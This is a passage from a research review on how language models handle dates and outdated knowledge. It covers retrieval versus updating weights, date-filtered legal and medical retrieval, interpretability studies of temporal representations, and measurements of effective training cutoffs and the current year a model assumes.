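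In April 2023 GPT-4, whose training text ended in 2021, answered 28.6% of test questions correctly. With Google results in the prompt, it answered 75.6% correctly. The researchers labelled each result with its date and put the newest last, closest to the question. The score rose from 12.0% to 59.2% on fast-changing facts and from 4.0% to 77.6% on slow-changing ones. Part of the increase came from GPT-4 no longer refusing to answer, as it had on 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts. Under more lenient scoring, which judged only the main answer, the overall score rose from 46.4% to 77.8%.

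The number of search results mattered more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen. In a simpler version of the prompt, sorting the results by date gave 74.8% and random order gave 72.4%. Newer chatbots have built-in search, which still corrects most answers to simple questions about the present, though some errors remain.

StreamingQA helps to explain that remainder, because Liška and colleagues also tested retrieval. The table gives F1 on the machine-written questions for a system that reads 64 retrieved passages. The collection included the 2020 news in every row.

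| Passages | Model that writes the answer | Recent news | Older news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Trained to the end of 2019 | 56.2 | 45.8 |
| Retrieved | Updated monthly in 2020 | 57.8 | 47.0 |
| Retrieved | Retrained to the end of 2020 | 57.0 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved, plus the article with the answer | Trained to the end of 2019 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| Human answering from the article | – | 77.4 | 78.1 |

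When models used retrieval, updating their weights added only one or two points. Guaranteeing that the right article was among the passages they were given added 16 points on recent news and 26 on older news, and the model with outdated weights then did almost as well as the updated ones (72.7 against 73.3). Failing to find the right article therefore lowered scores much more than outdated weights did.

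When the researchers added publication and question dates to the text that the retriever compared, the typical gap between the article it found and the right one fell from 1,101 days, or about three years, to 41 days. The dates did not help with questions about older news, perhaps because the retriever confused the date of the question with a date mentioned in it. Questions containing phrases such as "3 months ago" were the hardest.

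Updating the model's weights helped most with famous names. A well-known politician appears in thousands of similar articles, so the right article is hard to find, but the model has more chances to learn about that person in training.

### When the right answer is an old one

Search engines tend to favour recent pages, which is a problem when the question concerns an earlier date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) studied this in *Asking For An Old Friend* using German statutes, where a case usually depends on the law in force when the events took place. For example, if a police officer ordered a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge, the order was unlawful. The rule changed that August, and the order would be lawful under current law.

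The researchers used a language model to write questions like this from successive versions of six statutes, and legal experts accepted 312 of 697. In 115 questions, the version that applied was introduced after the tested models' training ended. In the others, an older version applied. The models answered from memory, with web search, or with a retrieval system that extracted the date of the case from the question and searched only the versions valid on that date. The table shows how often the models got the legal outcome right, excluding 84 harder questions that combined several provisions.

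| Law that applies | Model | Memory | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| New | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Old | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Old | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| Old | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a score of 40% or 50% is no better than guessing. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right, but none of its answers had fully correct legal reasoning. It applied the right version of the law in 16.5% of cases with web search and 74.8% with the date filter.

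With web search, models scored higher on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones, by 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was not significant when they answered from memory or used the date filter, so Prior and colleagues attribute it to the search rather than to the models. Removing the date filter from their own system lowered accuracy substantially.

Statutes suit this remedy unusually well because each version has a reliable date, unlike most web pages, and because each question stated when the events took place. Even with the filter, at most about half of the models' answers had fully correct reasoning, so finding the right text did not ensure that the models used it properly.

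Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built TempoMed-Bench from clinical guidelines that professional societies had revised. Each of its 721 multiple-choice questions is about a recommendation that differs between an old guideline and the newest one. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong ones and "I don't know".

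Accuracy on current recommendations declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' stated cutoffs. One likely reason is that other articles have had more time to cite and repeat older guidelines. When a question asked for the recommendation from a specific earlier year, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidance.

The researchers then gave two models agentic retrieval, in which a model chooses what to search for and can search several times. They tried two research systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can look up medical papers.

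| Model | Search system | Current guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Only GPT-5 with ToolUniverse improved by a large margin, and it still got almost half of the questions about older guidelines wrong. In one failure the researchers examined, the model found the right guideline, but a web search also returned other documents, and the model chose the wrong answer. They blame conflicts between the sources, though a single case can't show how common this is.

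A retrieved page can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Jang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that models with retrieval often give false answers even when they have found up-to-date information, and argued that developers should therefore update the weights too. The StreamingQA results suggest that updating the weights adds little when the right article is easy to recognise.

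### The two ways on one test

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) compared both ways of supplying new facts. They used facts that kept changing between January 2024 and October 2025, such as who was the world's richest person, and recorded each change from Wikipedia with its date. All the models they tested had a stated training cutoff before 2024.

The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Questions in the third column need one new fact, and those in the fourth need facts from several dates. The last column covers a general test unrelated to the changes.

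| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One new fact | Several dates | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 45.5% |
| Editing facts in the weights (MEMIT) | 25.2% | 8.0% | 1.4% | 42.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the new facts (LoRA) | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 40.3% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 45.4% |
| Retrieval organised by date (Chronos) | 50.5% | 92.4% | 63.8% | 50.6% |

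MEMIT changes particular facts by altering a small part of a model's weights. It damaged old knowledge without adding new knowledge. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, taught the model single facts but hardly helped it combine them, and it caused some forgetting.

Ordinary retrieval made the models much better on new facts and much worse on old ones. On questions about the years before 2024, GPT-4o fell from 61.3% to 9.9%. The collection held only facts from 2024 and 2025, so a search for the richest person in 2014 could return only people from the wrong decade. The models apparently relied on those passages over their training, which is the opposite of repeating an outdated answer.

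The researchers' own system, Chronos, ranks each stored fact by how well it matches the question in meaning and in time:

score = λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × e^(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the gap between the fact's date and the period the question is about, τ sets how quickly a fact loses value as the gap grows, and λ balances the two parts. Before answering, the system also prompts the model to write down what it learned in training about the period, then puts these facts and the retrieved ones on one timeline. Without this step, GPT-4o's accuracy on facts from before 2024 fell from 64.0% to 6.3%.

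The test favours retrieval because the questions about new facts came from the same dated facts that the system searched. On the open web, the system would first have to find those facts and work out their dates. The test also puts training at a disadvantage, because it includes only editing and light fine-tuning and omits continued pretraining with replay, the method that came closest to retraining in TiC-LM.

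## 2023–2026: What models represent internally about dates

In Liu, Cao and Li's test, retrieved passages misled GPT-4o about the years before 2024 even though many of the right answers were in its weights. In other cases the right answer may be missing from the weights. A developer can supply missing information only through new text, but a better prompt or a small change inside the model might bring out information it already has.

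Researchers have looked for stored dates using linear probes, attention heads and transcoder features. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that researchers fit to predict something such as a year. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. A transcoder feature is one unit of a separate network that researchers train to imitate part of a model. This network has many more units than the part it imitates, but only a few are active at once, which makes each one easier to interpret.

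### Reading dates from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to read dates out of Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used the death years of about 37,500 historical figures from 1000 BC to AD 2000, the release dates of about 31,300 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the publication dates of 28,400 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

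They ran each name or headline through the model and saved the activations at its last token. For each layer this gives a table A with one row per name. If Y holds the true dates, the probe is the set of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part is the squared error of the predicted dates. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise the names it was fitted on. λ sets the size of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark then used the probe to predict dates for names they had left out of the fitting.

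They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the true dates that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average date. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.83 on historical figures, 0.89 on songs, films and books, and 0.75 on headlines. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes that could fit curved relationships performed hardly better than linear ones.

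A probe might score well by combining cruder signals, such as "medieval" and "Victorian", and learning the date of each period from its training data. To check, the researchers left a whole century of figures, a decade of works or a year of headlines out of the training data, then tested the probe on it. The error barely changed for historical figures (0.115 to 0.119, where 0.5 is chance) and rose a little for works (0.105 to 0.122) and headlines (0.182 to 0.200). Leaving out a type of work, such as books, raised the error more, from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put those works in roughly the right order, so the error probably came from shifting the dates of the whole group.

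The names themselves also contain clues. "Blanche of Castile" looks older than "Carl Sagan" to anyone who has never heard of either. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by predicting the same dates from spelling alone, using only the fragments of two to four characters in each name. The share of the remaining variation that a probe explains is then

(R² of probe − R² of spelling) / (1 − R² of spelling)

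| Dates | Spelling alone, R² | Probe on 7B model, R² | Probe on 70B model, R² | Share of the rest explained, 7B | Share of the rest explained, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

The evidence is strongest for songs, films and books. For headlines, the smaller model's activations added little information beyond the wording itself. These shares are approximate because a better predictor based on spelling would lower them, but if perfect prediction is impossible, as it may be, they are too low.

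Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a model may not use a signal that can be read from its activations. A composer's century, for example, might be readable from activations that the model uses only to predict musical terms. They therefore ran a small test on one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model, which had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. They fixed the neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a work "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

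This shows that the neuron can influence a predicted date, at least for those works. But a release date never changes, so neither the neuron nor the probes show whether a model has stored which years someone held a post.

### Time vectors

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, looked for time in the weights instead. They fine-tuned T5 models on text from one year or month at a time and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They called the difference a time vector:

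τₜ = θₜ − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θₜ for the weights after fine-tuning on text from period t. Adding τₜ back to θ_pre simply gives the fine-tuned model again, but two vectors can be mixed before adding them:

θ = θ_pre + α τ_j + (1 − α) τ_k

With α at 0.5, the vectors for 2012 and 2016 give a model that should suit 2014, without any training on text from 2014.

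The table shows how a 3-billion-parameter T5 performed on the years between the earliest and the latest, which were 2012 and 2016 for news and 2015 and 2020 for politicians' tweets. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | News, perplexity | News summaries, ROUGE-L | Party of a politician, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the earliest year | 13.92 | 38.6 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the latest year | 13.84 | 35.1 | 69.7 |
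| Equal mix of the two | 13.77 | 38.9 | 77.7 |
| Best mix for each year | 13.75 | 40.1 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the tested year itself | 13.65 | 42.4 | 83.4 |

An equal mix did better than either end on all three tasks, though only slightly on summaries. The "best mix" scores overstate the method's performance because the researchers chose each mix by its result. The large gain on politicians' tweets may also have little to do with language. The task came from Luu and colleagues, and in their data the balance between the parties reversed between 2015 and 2020, so mixing the two ends may have evened out opposite biases in guessing the party.

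Time vectors from neighbouring years pointed in similar directions, and the more similar two vectors were, the better each model did on the other's year (correlations of 0.63 to 0.87 in absolute value). Models fine-tuned on a single month also did relatively well on the same month of other years. Holidays and sports seasons could explain that, and if so, the vectors encode the topics of a period in addition to anything like a date.

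Averaging the vectors for every year did not produce a model that handled all years. A small T5 built this way had a perplexity of 34.70 on news, worse than the best single-year model (34.45) and far worse than one trained on all the years shuffled together (29.17).

The researchers also tried to update a model trained on old labelled data by taking a vector from a later year's unlabelled text, subtracting the matching vector from the earlier year, and adding the difference to the model. Scores on later years rose. But on many tasks they also rose when the researchers only enlarged the original vector, which contains nothing from the later year, so part of the gain did not come from information about time.

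*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* applies the same arithmetic to retrievers. The researchers trained one retriever to favour documents from 2018 and another to favour those from 2021, then scored each from 0 to 100 on how near the top of its results the right documents came. On questions about 2018, the 2018 retriever scored 38.7, the 2021 retriever 23.2 and the retriever they started from 31.3. On questions about 2021, the three retrievers scored 11.6, 42.9 and 35.2 respectively. Mixing the two vectors improved results for 2019 and 2020 without further training, even for questions that named no year.

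These experiments are causal tests because they changed the models' weights and then measured the effect. However, the researchers had separated the dates themselves by training on one period at a time. The results show that training on a year of text moves a model's weights in a consistent direction, but not that a model trained on shuffled text from all years keeps those years separate.

### Matching a fact with its date

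In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues tested how reliably ordinary models link facts to dates. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 521,000 statements about 2,003 well-known facts from Wikidata. Each fact was true for a single period that lasted more than three years and ended before 2021, so every model they tested could have learned it as a past fact.

The test keeps the question and answer the same and changes only the date. For example, it compares "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama" with the same words beginning "In 1998". A model wins the comparison if

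P(answer | question, right date) > P(answer | question, wrong date)

The dates were whole years, months or single days, and there were hundreds of comparisons for each fact. Guessing would win half of them.

The researchers tested 18 models with 450 million to 70 billion parameters. The five most robust won 72 to 83% of comparisons. On average, the probability of the answer was highest for dates within the true period and fell gradually on either side. It was also high for the years when a fact began or ended, probably because writers mention those years most often.

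Models won every comparison about a fact much less often. The best by this measure, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, did so for only 6% of facts, or about 10% when the dates were whole years. Most of the other models stayed below 2%. Because each fact involves many comparisons and one wrong answer is enough to fail, these low figures alone don't show that the models were often wrong.

Even on facts for which a model won at least 95% of comparisons, some of its errors were large. The researchers measured how far each wrong date that had beaten a right one was from the middle of the true period, in multiples of that period's length. In 9% of cases the distance was at least three times the length. For an eight-year presidency, that means a date at least 24 years from the midpoint, a mistake that someone who knew when the president served would not make.

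A model that got every comparison about a fact right at one level of precision, such as years, still failed at another, such as months, 38% of the time. Explaining in the prompt that years consist of months raised the success rate only from 62% to 68%.

The test compares one answer across dates but not with other answers. A model could assign "Obama" a higher probability for 2011 than for 1998 and still rank another president first for 2011, so the win rates do not measure how often a model would answer dated questions correctly. They show that models link facts to dates, but only loosely.

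### Attention heads for dated facts

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, searched for the parts of a model that produce this link. They estimated how much each part matters to a dated answer by switching it off:

score = ln P(right answer, whole model) − ln P(right answer, model without the part)

The parts with the highest scores form a "circuit" for that fact. Park and colleagues built circuits for facts about eight subjects in 1999, 2004 and 2009, including David Beckham's clubs and the presidents of South Korea. They compared these with circuits for undated facts, such as the colour of a fruit's inside. A few attention heads, which they called temporal heads, appeared in nearly all the dated circuits and in none of the undated ones. These heads attended mainly to the words giving the year and to the subject.

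The table shows the results of setting the output of these heads to zero. Scores are the average probability given to the right answer for facts, and F1 for general questions.

| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Facts without dates | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
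| Phi-3 mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Removing the heads made the models worse at recalling dated facts and barely affected their recall of other facts, so the heads contribute to dated recall. But the models kept 73% to 88% of their original score without them, so dated recall must depend mostly on other parts of the model. In Llama-2, errors increased around the years when a new person took over a post, and removing one head did more damage for 2004 than for 2002.

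The heads also became active, though less strongly, when the prompt described a year without naming it, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In another test, the researchers took one head's output from prompts that the model answered correctly and added it to a prompt that the model got wrong. The model's answer about the Russian presidency then changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for that year. Of all the model's heads, this one produced the most successful changes.

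### Following the year from the prompt to the answer

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how models use the year in a prompt to recall facts. The study tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TempLAMA questions in the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". It included only cases in which a model correctly gave different answers for two years, such as Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020.

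The first experiment blocked attention to the year. Blocking it from the words "Cristiano Ronaldo" lowered the probability of the right answer, mainly in the early and middle layers. Blocking it from the last word of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, lowered that probability from the middle layers onward. Blocking it from the word "played" had little effect. Information about the year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, through the name and directly to the end of the prompt.

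To test the route through the name, they ran the model on the 2020 question but replaced its activations at the end of the name with those from the 2010 question. The score for Real Madrid rose, the score for Juventus fell, and scores for other years' answers hardly changed. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other people's names, produced at most about a quarter of this effect. So by the middle layers, the activations at the name represent something closer to "Ronaldo in 2010" than to Ronaldo plus a separate year.

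The model still has to extract the right kind of fact, here a club. Niwa and colleagues identified the heads whose attention to the name changed most when the type of fact changed, and cut what those heads passed from the name to the last word. This changed the model's first choice in 52 to 67% of cases, compared with 8 to 12% for random heads of similar weight. Cutting the heads whose attention changed most with the year changed the first choice in only 2 to 5% of cases. That fits the earlier result, since the year has already changed the activations at the name, and heads that attend to the name need not respond to the year again.

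On the direct route, information about the year passes to the last word, where feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, use it to favor one answer. Niwa and colleagues inserted into the 2020 run only the information that the last word had received from "2010". This restored 37 to 49% of the difference in scores between the two answers, but at most 1% when they also held the feed-forward layers at the last word to their 2020 outputs.

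The effects of the two routes roughly added up, and most questions used both, in proportions that depended on the type of fact. For political posts, 64 to 75% of the effect came through the person's name, compared with 20 to 46% for sports teams. The researchers did not find out why. They tested only English sentences that begin with the year. The route through the name would not work in a question that ends "in 2010", because the year comes after the name.

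Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, looked inside the feed-forward layers, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. A transcoder takes a layer's input x and learns to reproduce its output in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec are the transcoder's learned weights, σ is a function that sets most entries of f to zero, and ŷ is the approximation of the layer's output. Each entry of f is a feature. The researchers kept the features with the most influence on answers and sorted them by the years for which they were active, measured at the tokens that give the year. They found 31 that were active for every year from 2020 to 2024, all in layers 4 to 7, and about 40 for each single year.

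One feature in layer 7 responded to text about the coronavirus pandemic. Several in layer 14 were active for people, places and events of some years but not others. One of these had the automatic label "terms related to stock market activity", so such labels are an uncertain guide to what a feature does.

The researchers then reversed and enlarged the 31 features shared by all years. When the question included the year, this lowered the model's F1 from between 0.90 and 0.93 to between 0.30 and 0.49. It also made the answer to an undated version of the question, such as who "most recently" won, more likely than the answer to the dated one. Doing the same to 31 random features lowered F1 to between 0.74 and 0.83 and did not cause that reversal. The modified model also did worse than the unmodified model given the undated question (0.43 to 0.55), so it was not just falling back on its usual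 answer. Many of its answers were wrong under every expected reading of the question. Reversing the features instead of switching them off may exaggerate how much the model normally depends on them.

Trying to set the year worked less well. The researchers gave the model undated questions and amplified one year's features fivefold. F1 against the answers for that year rose from 0.02–0.09 to 0.09–0.21, still well below the 0.15–0.42 reached when the question included the year. They had amplified the features at nearly every token and left words such as "most recently" in place, which may have given the model conflicting signals.

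Reversing the shared features had no effect on arithmetic and common-sense questions in Gemma and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. It had a large effect on the same questions in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the features are not specific to time in that model. The Qwen transcoders also imitated their model less faithfully.

### Causal tests and correlations

The table separates the results obtained by changing something from those obtained only by observing a model.

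| Claim | What researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations contain the dates of people, works and headlines | Fitted probes | Correlation, partly due to spelling |
| One neuron affects a predicted decade | Fixed its value | Causal, for three works |
| Weights fine-tuned on neighbouring years are similar | Compared weights | Correlation |
| Mixing the weights of two years suits the years between | Changed weights | Causal, in models fine-tuned by year |
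| A date in the prompt changes the probability of an answer, unreliably | Changed the date | Causal for the prompt, with no evidence about the model's parts |
| Certain heads help with dated facts | Set their output to zero | Causal, with a modest effect |
| The year reaches the answer by two routes | Blocked and replaced signals | Causal, for one form of sentence |
| Some features respond to the events of particular years | Observed their activity | Correlation |
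| Features shared by all years support dated answers | Reversed them | Causal, though random changes also did harm |

Govindan and colleagues describe their layer-14 features as at odds with Park and colleagues' results, because Park's method found temporal heads only in layers 0, 2 and 7 of the same Gemma model. Both findings can be right. Park's method searched attention heads and Govindan's searched feed-forward layers, and Niwa and colleagues found that both kinds of component take part, at different depths. Niwa and colleagues also found a much larger effect than Park and colleagues did, which makes sense because they weakened a tenth of all the heads in a model, while Park and colleagues removed only one or two.

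Outdated answers seem to come from both missing and unused information. Some dated facts are probably weak or absent in these models. Park and colleagues' models gave the right dated answer an average probability of only 22 to 35%. They scored higher on undated facts, but those were often easier. Niwa and colleagues found that smaller models answered too few changing facts correctly to study. Other information is present but unused. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025), Govindan's group changed activations in the lower layers of Llama-2 models as they answered, without further training. This moved their answers towards a chosen period about as well as fine-tuning did. For smaller models and questions that they had been confident about, it worked better than fine-tuning or putting the date in the prompt.

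The causal studies explain successful recall better than mistakes, because Niwa and colleagues included only questions that the models had answered correctly. Their questions also always stated a year. When a question gives no year, a model has to rely on some assumption about the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models favoured the past tense even for future events, and more strongly after fine-tuning.

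## 2024–2026: Which year a model answers from

When a question gives no year, averaging over the training data favours answers from the period that left the most text. Measurements since 2024 show that this period is often years before the stated cutoff. They also show that a model can answer with facts from one year, use verb tenses that suit another, and name a third when asked what year it is.

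### Finding the page version a model predicts best

Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs without access to the training data. They looked for the version of a document that a model predicts best:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited English Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
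3. For each month they averaged the results over all pages, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%.
4. They rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. If p(m) is the average perplexity for month m, the relative perplexity is

r(m) = (p(m) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

The month where r is 0 is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. A model trained mostly on 2019 versions of the pages will predict their 2019 wording better than their 2023 wording.

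Van Adrichem and colleagues later applied the same method to five newer models, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. The table combines results from both groups.

| Model | End of training text | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 months |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 3 years |
| OLMo 7B | 2023 | Early 2020 | About 3 years |
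| RedPajama 7B | 2023 | Mid-2019 | About 4 years |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 4 years 7 months |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 5 years 3 months |

GPT-J trained on the Pile, whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, so the method found exactly the right month and the model's six-month gap is not really a lag. In a second test, on *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication, perplexity rose in early 2020 for the models whose web text ended that year, as expected.

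The method is less precise than the single months in the table suggest. Falcon-RW's perplexity was low from late 2019 to early 2021, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating an effective cutoff as a spread of dates. The rescaling also hides how much perplexity differs between months, because it makes shallow and deep dips look the same size. The most edited pages also change faster than most of Wikipedia.

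### Why the effective cutoff is early

To explain the lags, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text for copies of the same pages. They counted a document as a copy if its text differed from a monthly version by less than 20%, and assigned it to the month whose version it matched most closely. The months with the most copies generally had the lowest perplexity.

One cause is old text in new crawls. A crawl from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. RedPajama includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the corpus are from before 2023. The model's perplexity was lowest around mid-2019, the period most of those older copies come from.

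The other cause is deduplication that misses copies. Some surviving copies in these corpora differed only in spaces or citation numbers. Successful deduplication can also make the effective cutoff earlier. Pythia models trained on the Pile, which contains three copies of Wikipedia, had a sharp perplexity minimum at March 2020. In versions trained on a deduplicated Pile, the minimum was less sharp and fell earlier, because deduplication removed the extra copies of the newest version but left older versions from web pages.

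The averaging formula applies here to whole pages, so a developer who wants a later effective cutoff can shift the average toward the newest version of a page by repeating it in the training data.

### Questions with many successive answers

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured which year models answer questions from. Its dataset, TAQA, has 20,148 questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia tables listing something year by year, with answers taken from the tables. Each question has at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023, and 15.6 on average. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found 185 sound. The questions contain no dates, so the year whose answers a model matches best is the year it answers from.

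Llama 2 has a stated cutoff of September 2022, but the year it answered from was 2019. The 70-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 17.2 out of 100 against the answers for 2022, and 55.9 when the researchers accepted an answer that was right in any year since 2000. Some of that difference is luck, since a guess has many more answers it could match, but the model often gave an answer that had once been true.

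The lag also appears when a question names the year. Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, tested models on TempLAMA. Scores peaked between 2015 and 2017 and then fell, although every model's training text ran to 2021 or later. Alpaca, a small model derived from LLaMA, placed the American football player Tom Brady at the New England Patriots in 2020, the year he joined the Tampa Bay Buccaneers. The researchers call this temporal inertia and suggest it happens because there is more text about older facts, the same cause the averaging formula implies.

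Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of moving Llama 2 to a later year:

- **Prompting.** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and put five sample questions with answers for that year before it.
- **Fine-tuning to one year.** They trained the model on 5,000 questions with the answers for the target year, and no date in the text. They chose questions for which the model already came close to the right answer in at least one of ten attempts, so that training would bring out stored facts instead of adding new ones.
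- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each question, they picked the latest year for which the model could produce the answer, and trained it to name that year before answering.

The table shows F1 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Answers for 2021 | Answers for 2022 | Answers for any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 56.7 |
| Prompt naming 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
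| Fine-tuning to 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning to 2022 raised the score for that year by 62%, and the prompt did almost as well. The model therefore already had many of the newer answers in its weights but gave older ones by default. Fine-tuning changed the default, so users no longer needed to mention a date.

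Training in the question format does not explain the gain. Training on TAQA questions with answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model towards the present. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an ordinary question set, moved it towards 2017, perhaps because the set dates from about then. The gain was also no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones, as it would have been if the model had memorised answers.

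Fine-tuning also worked for the past, raising the score for 2010 to 2.8 times its original level. The model did best on 2019 and worse on 2022, probably because less of the training text described 2022. Even the best score for 2022 was under 28, so neither method came close to making the model reliable about its final year.

### The year a model implies and the year it declares

In August 2026, Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford tested in two ways whether a model consistently treats the same year as the current one.

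The first uses the verb tense that a model predicts after a phrase such as "In 1960 there". The implied year, which the paper calls the associative current year, is the first year y for which

P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

These five verbs received over 90% of the probability in every model tested. Across 13 base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned), the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training text, compared with 2.71 years for estimates from Cheng and colleagues' method. The comparison is a little unfair because the older method estimates which period dominates a model's copies of Wikipedia, not when the training text ends, so both estimates can be right for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has an implied year of 2022 and an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of 2019.

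A likely reason tense keeps up better than facts is that people write little about a year before it arrives, so once the year is over, a modest amount of text saying "In 2022 there was" outweighs everything that said "will be". The name of a new coach, by contrast, has to outweigh years of text about the old one. The researchers' test of facts fits this explanation. They asked OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Winter Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%.

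The implied year depends on the pretraining text. OLMo 2 is pretrained in two stages, first on general web text and then on a smaller curated mix. The 1-billion-parameter model's implied year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second, while the 7-billion-parameter model's went from 2022 to 2024. Fine-tuning changed neither year much.

The second measure is the declared year, which is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten prompts that ask for the current year, directly or indirectly. The base version of the smaller OLMo 2 averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and assigned a probability of about 6% to the year it gave. After fine-tuning, all ten prompts produced 2023, with a probability of about 60%.

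To find out what had changed, the researchers fine-tuned the model again on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, every answer was 2021. When they added 200 to every four-digit number, the model gave the year as 2223. So learning to follow instructions makes the answers consistent, and the years in the fine-tuning examples largely determine which year the model gives.

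### Changing one year and not the other

Next, the researchers tried to move both years to a chosen target. They put a sentence such as "The current year is 2058" in the system prompt, the instructions that software places before a user's question. They also tested the models fine-tuned on shifted years, and they edited the weights, using MEMIT for the implied year and a similar method, ROME, for the declared year. The table covers versions of the smaller OLMo 2, and each cell gives the declared year followed by the implied year.

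| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the declared year | Edit of the implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

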